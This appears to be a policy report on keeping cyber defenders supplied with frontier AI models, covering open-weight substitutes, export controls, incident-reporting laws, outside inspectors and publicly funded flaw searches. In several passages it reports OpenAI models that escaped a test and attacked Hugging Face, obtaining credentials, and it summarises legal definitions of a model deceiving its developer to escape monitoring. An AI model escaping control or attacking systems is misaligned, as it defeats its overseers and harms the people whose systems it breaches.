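Model scores understate what a weaker model can do when experts build tools around it. Riegler and colleagues took an open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. They built a system around it that scanned code for suspicious patterns, supplied a hand-made collection of attacks and ran the target program under a tool that detects memory errors. The whole system found all nine weaknesses planted in a program. Without the hand-made parts, the model found none when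 the researchers required a crash as proof, though it named the right line of code for two.

The paper concludes that governments should assess whole systems, because a rule that covers only models misses much of the danger. The experiment supports that conclusion, but its 9 of 9 result is less reassuring for a country without Mythos than it looks. The result came almost entirely from the hand-made parts, and it is much easier to prepare patterns and attacks for nine planted weaknesses than for the unknown weaknesses in a real telephone exchange.

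AgentFlow, another system that Riegler and colleagues discuss, is better evidence that other models can substitute for the leading ones. It automatically rewrites the software around a model and keeps the changes that work. Using a mid-sized open-weight model and 192 graphics chips for a week, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. A European agency could afford that, and so could a hostile one. But OpenAI's customers can also build good software around GPT-6.2 Astra, so better software improves everyone's results without necessarily closing the gap between those who have Astra and those who don't.

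Different models may also find different flaws. The security vendor Echo compared three models and found that they had only one of 121 candidate flaws in common, which suggests that an organisation with a single supplier will miss many flaws. Echo has products to sell, and its figure may overstate how much the models differ. The candidates include false alarms, which rarely coincide. Runs of the same model also produce different findings, as Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD did, so some of the difference may be chance. Comparing three models with three runs of one model would show how much.

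### Relying on Chinese models

In July, the AI company Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off an attack by several OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Most strong open-weight models are Chinese, however, so a government that adopts them to escape dependence on Washington will partly depend on Beijing.

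The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with the cheap Huawei equipment that small American telephone companies bought and the country later spent billions of dollars removing. It warns that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own isolated machines need not worry that the model will send the ministry's code to China, but the model might still miss a certain kind of flaw or write a patch that adds a new weakness. Having a second model and an engineer check each patch would catch much of this, and is good practice with American models too. The committee has an interest in the comparison because it wants the United States to build a competing product.

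The supply of new Chinese models is a more immediate worry. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have made their recent models worse at cyberattacks and better at defending against them. These models include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that AISI and CAISI tested. Alibaba released its newest flagship without the weights, so nobody else can run the full version.

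On 16 October China's government also proposed export controls on 23 kinds of AI technology. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that they would cover, among others, models that have at least two trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does, and are trained on what China defines as important data. The draft would also restrict exports of AI tools for finding flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences, so the rules might change little. But according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters had to start registering at once, before the draft became law.

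*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that Indian companies that build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models now face uncertainty about future releases. The US government could add to that uncertainty. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports in July that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a move that Microsoft, Nvidia and many smaller companies opposed. An Indian firm that runs a Chinese model on a rented American cloud could lose access to the model if either government restricts it.

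Neither government can delete a copy that the firm has already downloaded, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the weights themselves. This is sensible and costs little. The stored copy will slowly fall behind newer models, though. If Chinese developers keep weakening their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, Kimi K3 could remain the best available substitute for exploit work for some time.

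### What else a country can buy or negotiate

Stored weights are useless without computers to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running models, serving government and critical infrastructure, would cost from tens of millions of dollars to the low hundreds of millions. Many countries could afford this, and it would have kept a weaker service going in June. Such a facility only works if operators have practised switching to it, and one owned by an American cloud company would still leave the country dependent on an American company. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in the think tank's index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

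Small countries can share the cost. The EU plans four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 chips each. It will have to import the chips, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, but running a model takes far less of both than training one. It would be harder to decide who uses the machines first in an emergency like the one over PHP, when 27 governments might want them at the same time. The governments would need to agree on the order beforehand.

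Guarantees from Washington are the only item on Woodward and Rogoyski's list that would preserve access to the best models. The two want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. An exemption for named allied organisations in June could have spared ENISA a summer of waiting. But a government that feels threatened can break a promise, and the example of Galileo suggests that Europeans would plan for that. Countries would also have to offer something in return, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for American technology. The EU can use the Dutch machines that chipmakers need as leverage, but Kenya has much less to offer.

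The paper puts the cost of independent testing and skilled staff at tens of millions of dollars a year. The other purchases depend on this spending, so it would be a mistake to fund it last. In Forescout's study of networking components, people spent 80 hours checking what the models had produced in ten hours. A country with a model but no skilled staff would have a long list of suspected flaws and no way of telling which were real. However, many trained people move to wherever the best computers are.

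Woodward and Rogoyski think that a poor country gets the most protection per pound from basic security, and European figures support this. In an ENISA survey, 45 percent of companies that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, and 43 percent had not assessed their security in a year (Help Net Security, *EU cyber scores look healthy*, 2026). If Mythos found a flaw in a Greek hospital's records system and the maker fixed it within days, the hospital could still be exposed three months later because nobody had installed the patch. After the December result, the British agency advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor, neither of which requires access to a leading model.

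### Whether the gap closes or comes back

The test results can be read to mean that the dependence is brief. If open-weight models match today's best within four to seven months, a country that lost access today would have an equally good model by then, which it could keep permanently and run on its own machines.

The models these countries could use instead can also fall behind the leading ones within months. Kimi K3 dropped from third in the world for general ability in July to ninth two months later, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), although the model itself had not got worse. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese developers could fall as much as nine months behind, as the United States tightens its controls on chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

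*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model *m* months behind the leader can complete tasks 2^(−*m*/4.7) times as long as the leader can, which is 55 percent for a lag of four months, 36 percent for seven and 27 percent for nine. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded this trend, so the true percentages may be lower.

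Open-weight models can end a country's dependence on the leading developers for some security work, but not all of it. Searching a router component for a missing length check is a fixed task, and once an open-weight model can do it well, no government can take that ability away. For rehearsing the most advanced attacks, however, the dependence returns with each new generation of models, and there is no sign in the figures for late 2026 that this is about to stop.

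How much this matters to an organisation depends on who is likely to attack it. CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A Danish water company that mostly faces such criminals could defend itself with a similar model, provided it patches quickly. A foreign ministry has to expect attacks from the intelligence services of the two countries where the leading developers are based, and those services may have the newest model when the ministry loses its own access.

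## Proposals for disclosure duties, outside inspection and public access

Laws in three American states and the European Union require companies to report certain dangers from AI models or certain flaws in software. None of these laws would have required OpenAI or the security firm Calif to tell a public body about the PHP flaws in August 2026, and none would have kept AI models available to defenders when Anthropic withdrew its own in June. Researchers, think tanks and companies have proposed ways to fill both gaps. The least demanding proposal would require little more than a series of meetings.

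### What companies already have to report

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest AI models | "Critical safety incidents" involving their models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
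| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
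| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14, since September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices | Flaws in their own products that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | A national response team and ENISA | A warning in 24 hours and details in 72 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern for the other two states. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. In two, people are hurt because someone stole or tampered with a model, or because the developer lost control of it. In the third, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The fourth is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a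 model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

The PHP flaws fit none of these descriptions, because they were errors in somebody else's software and nobody had yet exploited them. Even a ruinous attack through PHP might not have fit, because a criminal who directs a model step by step is supervising it.

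Woodward and Rogoyski describe a closer case, in which OpenAI models that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face in July. The models obtained credentials and found a previously unknown flaw along the way. Unless people were hurt or the damage passed $1 billion, California's law would require a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way described above. That report would be about the models' behaviour, and the law does not separately require a report of the flaw.

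The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also lets the attorney general seek up to $3 million for a repeated violation, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, as passed by the state senate, defines catastrophic risk as California does. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a water company would not learn much from the reports even if they did mention flaws.

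Both states come slightly closer to regulating access by requiring a developer that releases a large model to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. Anthropic could apparently comply by stating that vetted customers get a version with fewer safeguards. It would not have to publish how many applicants it refuses, or give them a reason.

Of the five, the Cyber Resilience Act deals most directly with flaws. From December 2027, Article 13 will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a third-party component to tell the component's maintainer. The company in our router example would then have to report the missing length check to the volunteer who maintains the code. An AI developer that finds the same flaw while searching open-source projects has no such duty unless it uses the component in a product of its own. Any report under Article 13 goes to the maintainer,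 who was the only party that already knew about the flaw in the PHP case.

### Who would have to report a discovered flaw

A legislature could require anyone who uses an AI model to find a severe flaw in widely used software to notify a defensive cyber agency as well as the maintainer. The published proposals do not go this far. Woodward and Rogoyski want reporting rules for attacks that use AI, and legal protection for developers that disclose them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from a Washington think tank, proposes that CISA design a system for tracking breaches and later hand the routine work to a new research centre. Such a system could have helped with PHP from about 17 October, when Amazon detected an attempted attack, but it would have had no information about the flaws in August.

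A duty on AI developers alone would also miss many of those who find flaws, including Calif, which reported the PHP error before OpenAI did. A law limited to companies with $500 million in revenue would cover OpenAI but not Calif. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a dangerous system should fall on whoever controls all of it, including the software around the model, and that European law has no clear category for that party. The same reasoning about control applies to the duty to report flaws.

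Telling an agency early doesn't guarantee a quick warning to the public. Agarwal, writing for the RSA Conference, a large security gathering, describes two flaws that people found with AI's help in 2026. CISA coordinated their disclosure. The maintainers began committing fixes within a day of the reports, but the advisories followed seven and eleven weeks later, and one project never issued a numbered release containing its fix. If the code was public, attackers could have read the fixes throughout those weeks. A notification duty would therefore need a second deadline, for the agency to warn the public.

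### Inspectors inside the companies

Outsiders have begun to work inside two developers by agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

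OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

In November METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The public could still read METR's estimate and its criticism that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the speed-up, but had no way to check those conclusions.

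Similar terms would suit admission decisions. An inspector could draw 200 applications at random, compare each decision with Anthropic's published criteria, and report how many refusals lacked an adequate reason and whether foreign applicants waited longer. Anthropic could black out every applicant's name without weakening the result.

How a developer handles discovered flaws is harder to inspect safely. The inspector would need to see when the developer found each flaw, when somebody confirmed it, when the maintainer was told and when a patch came out. Those records would reveal which flaws were still unpatched, and a spy could steal them from any inspector who had them. To limit that risk, the inspector could work only on the developer's own machines and publish totals, such as the number of severe flaws that went unreported for more than 90 days. The developer would have a good reason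 to redact details of an unpatched flaw, but not the length of the delay. Inspectors would also need to know how maintainers repair software, which is a different skill from testing whether a model behaves dangerously.

A bank can't send its examiners away, and they can have a supervisor order changes, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Illinois will give outsiders a stronger legal position from 2028, when large developers must pay for annual independent audits. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer has 30 days to publish a "high-level summary" of the report. The state can demand the full version. If legislators wanted outsiders to check admissions and flaw handling,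 adding both to these audits would probably be easier than creating a new inspectorate.

### Published criteria, and someone to appeal to

In June Vaibhav Garg of Comcast called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process" for widening access to the strongest models. Broadband Breakfast reports that he compared the situation to the 1990s, when the industry had not yet agreed on how to disclose flaws. He worried that if companies decided privately who gets access, they might leave out organisations that everybody's security depends on.

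Garg did not describe an appeal, but one could work as follows. Suppose Anthropic refuses a Danish grid operator access to its top tier. Anthropic would have to name the criterion the operator failed to meet. An outside reviewer would examine the evidence within, say, two weeks, and could order Anthropic to decide again and give written reasons. The reviewer would not order Anthropic to admit the operator, because Anthropic would bear much of the blame if somebody then misused the account.

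A panel like this would need a few security engineers and lawyers, and would cost little compared with almost anything else in this field. New York already has a way to pay for such an office, since the RAISE Act charges large developers a share of the Act's administrative costs. But the Act gives private parties no right to sue, so a refused applicant could not use it as it stands. A Danish operator would also need the panel to accept foreign complaints, which American legislators have little reason to pursue. The EU could more plausibly require an appeal process for applicants in its own territory.

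### Defenders first

Most proposals for wider access would put defenders ahead of other customers. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call this "differential access", a term from their 2025 report. That report suggested small, trusted coalitions between AI developers and companies such as Apple and CrowdStrike, about a year before Anthropic built one.

One proposal gives two ways to decide who comes first. The first is reach, which favours cloud companies and security firms because improving their tools helps all their customers. Anthropic's 100-million-person test is similar. The second is the severity of the consequences, which favours power, water, transport and communications, and would also take into account how long a service takes to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes may be back in hours, while a damaged water plant may need days, so the water plant could deserve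 priority even if it serves fewer people.

Their main argument is that access to a model is of little use to such a plant unless somebody turns the model into a tool that fits the plant's equipment, tests it on a simulated copy, and sends engineers to install it alongside the staff. They want the government to lead this work, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. They do not estimate the total cost. For a sense of scale, ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals, and one of its teams is building a simulated hospital for tests.

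More than 100 technology, security and financial companies asked for something similar in an open letter at the end of August. According to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), they wanted governments, AI developers and security vendors to give infrastructure operators more access to defensive models and more help in using them. IANS's specialists thought readiness was harder to achieve than access. They are probably right, because a telephone company with two technicians could do little with access to Mythos.

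A government that draws up a priority list can also use it to exclude people. Daniel Castro, who heads a technology think tank, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that a later administration could turn the voluntary review in June's executive order into an approval process. His worry is plausible, since the White House objected in April to a longer list of Mythos users.

### Supply with notice before withdrawal

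Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to models with the supply of energy and weapons, where allies make standing promises to each other. The main terms they want from Washington, covered in the last section, include published criteria and advance consultation. They also want notice and transition terms in customers' contracts, and a right to buy a fallback if the main supply stops. Under their proposals, governments would list the loss of a model in their national risk registers, next to floods and power cuts.

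A contract could not have stopped the June withdrawal, because Anthropic was obeying a government order, but it could have settled what happened next. For example, it could have given a Glasswing partner the right to keep Mythos Preview. Instead, Anthropic decided which partners kept it. Only a promise from the American government could have kept Mythos 5 running for a French bank. France's president warned afterwards that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

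For this reason the two authors also ask producer countries for schemes that keep serving allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when everyone else loses access. Such a scheme combines priority with a guarantee, and would have been more useful in June than either alone. The approved list of 26 June was an improvised version, for American institutions only.

They also advise customers to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model. A NATO defence ministry would in practice ignore the advice about different countries, because the only producer countries that matter are the United States and China. The rest is sensible but costs money, since each supplier needs its own contract, security review and trained staff.

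### Searching essential software at public expense

The most detailed spending plan is older than Mythos. In August 2025 Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, proposed a national programme to find and repair flaws in the open-source code that infrastructure depends on. Brundage, in *Operation Patchlight*, asks for $2.4 billion over three years from government, charities and industry:

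- $1.4 billion would go to non-profit organisations that search and repair the most heavily used projects: $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027.
- $1 billion would go in fast grants to companies and non-profits that build AI tools for hospitals, power plants and similar operators.
- AI developers would add at least $1 billion a year for five years in free or cheap use of their models. CISA would run or delegate a light check on who qualifies.

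Developers would also give maintainers early access to each new model. In return, the government could, for example, approve data centre sites faster. Anthropic and OpenAI now do part of this voluntarily by offering credits, though each company chooses who receives them.

Under this plan, non-profits search for flaws with public money. An agency could do the work directly, but maintainers may trust a non-profit more, and a non-profit has no reason to keep a flaw secret for its own use. Publicly funded searches have a decent record. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest, ending in 2025, for systems that find and patch flaws automatically. Channel Dive reports that the winner found flaws in U-Boot, which starts up many devices, and in several core Apache libraries. Another finalist found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let hackers cripple equipment common in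 infrastructure.

Brundage wrote his plan when the skill of finding flaws was still scarce. Maintainers already have far more reports than they can deal with, and more searching would lengthen the queue. Most of the money should now go to non-profits to pay people to inspect patches and contact maintainers, which his plan allows. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $300 million for 2026 would pay for 1,500 of them, compared with the PHP Foundation's eleven contracted developers.

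The grants for operators address the delay between a patch's release and its installation. Brundage cites an average of 491 days for hospitals to apply critical updates to their equipment. He imagines an assistant that works through ordinary email and chat, warns an administrator when a patch will conflict with other software, and drafts the change needed to resolve the conflict. Nobody has shown that such an assistant could safely update a ventilator, so a cautious hospital would try it first on office computers.

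### Public computers and short meetings

A government can also pay for computers, or for a model of its own. SB 53 provides for a public computing centre called CalCompute, which does not exist yet. A consortium of 14 people is to write a plan for it by January 2027, if the legislature funds the work. The plan must include a process for choosing which users and projects get time on the machines. Anthropic faces the same problem of deciding whom to admit, but Californians could read CalCompute's rules and vote out the people who approved them.

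Britain is further along. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030. They also report that a group of British firms planned to release an open-weight model in late 2026, built on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and a cluster that trains a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a national purpose costs only a few million dollars. A public computing centre would therefore mostly run models that others had trained, which is enough for a fallback.

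RAND, an American research organisation, made the smallest proposal. Its *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) calls for technical meetings in cycles of four to six weeks. In each cycle, practitioners from different industries would look at what AI tools can now do with code, review the results of Glasswing, Daybreak and similar programmes, and write concrete guidance for operators who want to start. Amy Robertson of MITRE, who spoke on the same panel as Garg, also wanted organisations with early access to share widely what they learn, and RAND's meetings would give them a place to do so.

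This would take little more than the participants' time, and the guidance could reach a rural utility that will never apply for access to Mythos. But the proposal depends on Glasswing's members describing their results frankly in front of competitors. They have published little so far, and a meeting gives them no new reason to disclose more.

### Two tests

The table tests each arrangement against two past events, the PHP case and the 19-day withdrawal in June. Nobody has published when governments first heard of the PHP flaws, so the test in that case is whether a public body would have known about them in August, when the first reports arrived, or soon after.

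| Arrangement | Who would run it, and the cost | Would a public body have heard about PHP sooner? | Would defenders have stayed supplied in June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present reporting laws | State agencies and EU bodies. Already funded | No. They cover incidents and flaws under attack | No. They give nobody a right to a model |
| A duty to notify an agency of severe flaws | A defensive cyber agency. Mainly staff | Yes, if the duty covers firms like Calif | No |
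| Inspectors inside developers | Non-profits or auditors. Mainly staff | No, unless their terms let them alert an agency | No. They could have reported later on who kept Mythos Preview, and why |
| Published criteria with appeal | An outside panel. Small, and developers could pay | No | No. The withdrawal was a government order, and might have ended before a ruling |
| Priority for defenders | Government and developers. No total, but one hospital programme costs over $40 million | Only if an agency had used its access to search PHP | Only if the order had exempted them |
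| Guaranteed supply | Governments, by agreement. Diplomatic effort and spare suppliers | No | Yes, if Washington had made the promise and kept it. A contract could have secured an older model |
| Publicly funded search | Non-profits, with CISA. $2.4 billion over three years | Probably, if they had to tell an agency what they found | Partly. They could have switched to OpenAI's models or Anthropic's older ones |
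| Public computers with open-weight models | National or regional bodies. Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | No | Yes, with a weaker model |
| RAND's meetings | A neutral convener. Participants' time | No. They produce guidance and don't handle live flaws | No. One cycle lasts longer than the withdrawal did |

Publicly funded search comes closest to passing both tests. PHP would have been near the top of any list of essential projects, and Calif took only 12 days to show that the old error was dangerous. The result is still only "probably" because Calif produced the first working attack, even though the Foundation was already using Mythos on PHP in 2026.

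A duty to notify and a guarantee of supply each pass one test clearly but fail the other. They don't conflict, so a government could adopt both.

### A central store of unpatched flaws

Any agency that receives early reports will collect material that thieves and foreign spies would want. The leak of the NSA's Windows exploit showed that such material can get out, and Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, already faces this risk.

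Anthropic's backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws is also such a collection, and private custody doesn't guarantee its safety. Just Security notes that at least one group gained access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, although this gave them the model, not the list of flaws. The risk of making another copy should therefore be compared with the risk from the copies that already exist, and each extra copy needs a purpose that justifies it.

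An agency can manage with much less than the full report. It could receive the product's name, the flaw's severity, the expected patch date and a hash of the report, and get the technical details only when it has to prepare a defence. Even such a short notice would have been risky in August. Two teams found the PHP error on the same day, so a spy who learned only that PHP had a critical flaw would have known to search PHP with a model. The notice should therefore go to very few people at first, and to more as the patch date approaches. The Cyber Resilience Act limits the risk differently, by requiring reports only of flaws that attackers are already using. Someone who stole those reports would gain less from them, but the agency would also receive them too late to prevent the first attacks.

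### Governments that would rather attack

A duty to report flaws could alert an agency that would rather exploit them than have them fixed. China's two-day reporting rule and the American review of which flaws to keep secret both allow this, and neither country is likely to renounce the practice.

If finders must tell the maintainer about a flaw no later than they tell the agency, work on the repair has already started, and a flaw that will be patched in ten weeks is less useful to a spy than one nobody else knows about. Ten weeks is still enough time to break into a ministry, however. Legislators could send the reports to a civilian agency, forbid it to pass them to intelligence services before the patch, and have an inspector check the access logs. Reporting to several countries at once also makes secret use less attractive, since each government must assume the others are patching. Such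 legal restrictions would be hard to enforce against an intelligence service, so a short period between notice and patch is the better protection.

### Guarantees that slow down a safety decision

A promise of continued supply could make a developer hesitate when it ought to act. Suppose Anthropic has promised member companies 30 days' notice before cutting off their access, and finds criminals using a stolen account at one of them to attack hospitals. It can close that account without breaking its promise to the others. But if it finds a way past the safeguards that works for everybody, waiting 30 days to cut off access would be far too long.

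The usual solution is an exception for emergencies, but almost anything can be called an emergency. The Commerce Department would certainly have claimed one in June. Even in an emergency, the guarantee could still require whoever withdraws the model to keep the previous version running for vetted defenders and to give an outside reviewer its reasons within a few days. Most of Anthropic's older models stayed online in June anyway, so the company could have met the first condition with little extra effort. Anthropic's pause on public releases in November would not have broken such a guarantee, because it took nothing away from existing users.

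### Whether public bodies have the skill

CISA is short of staff, and a public body that can't tell a severe flaw from a trivial one would only add delay. Higher budgets alone won't fix this quickly, since AI developers and security firms compete for the same few people.

Some proposals avoid the problem by relying on experts outside government. Brundage would pay non-profits. CSIS wants a federally funded research centre, which the government would pay for and an outside organisation would run. Such centres can generally offer better salaries than the civil service, and CSIS would let this one examine a developer's training data and model weights. DARPA got its flaw-finding systems by offering prizes to teams it did not employ. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can also hire the experts itself, though building up its expertise took years.

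The skill required also varies with the task. Checking that a developer reported a flaw within 30 days takes a clerk with access to the dates, and judging an appeal takes a few engineers. Searching PHP for a flaw that its own developers missed takes some of the best people in the field. A government that starts with the first two tasks will have time to recruit for the third.
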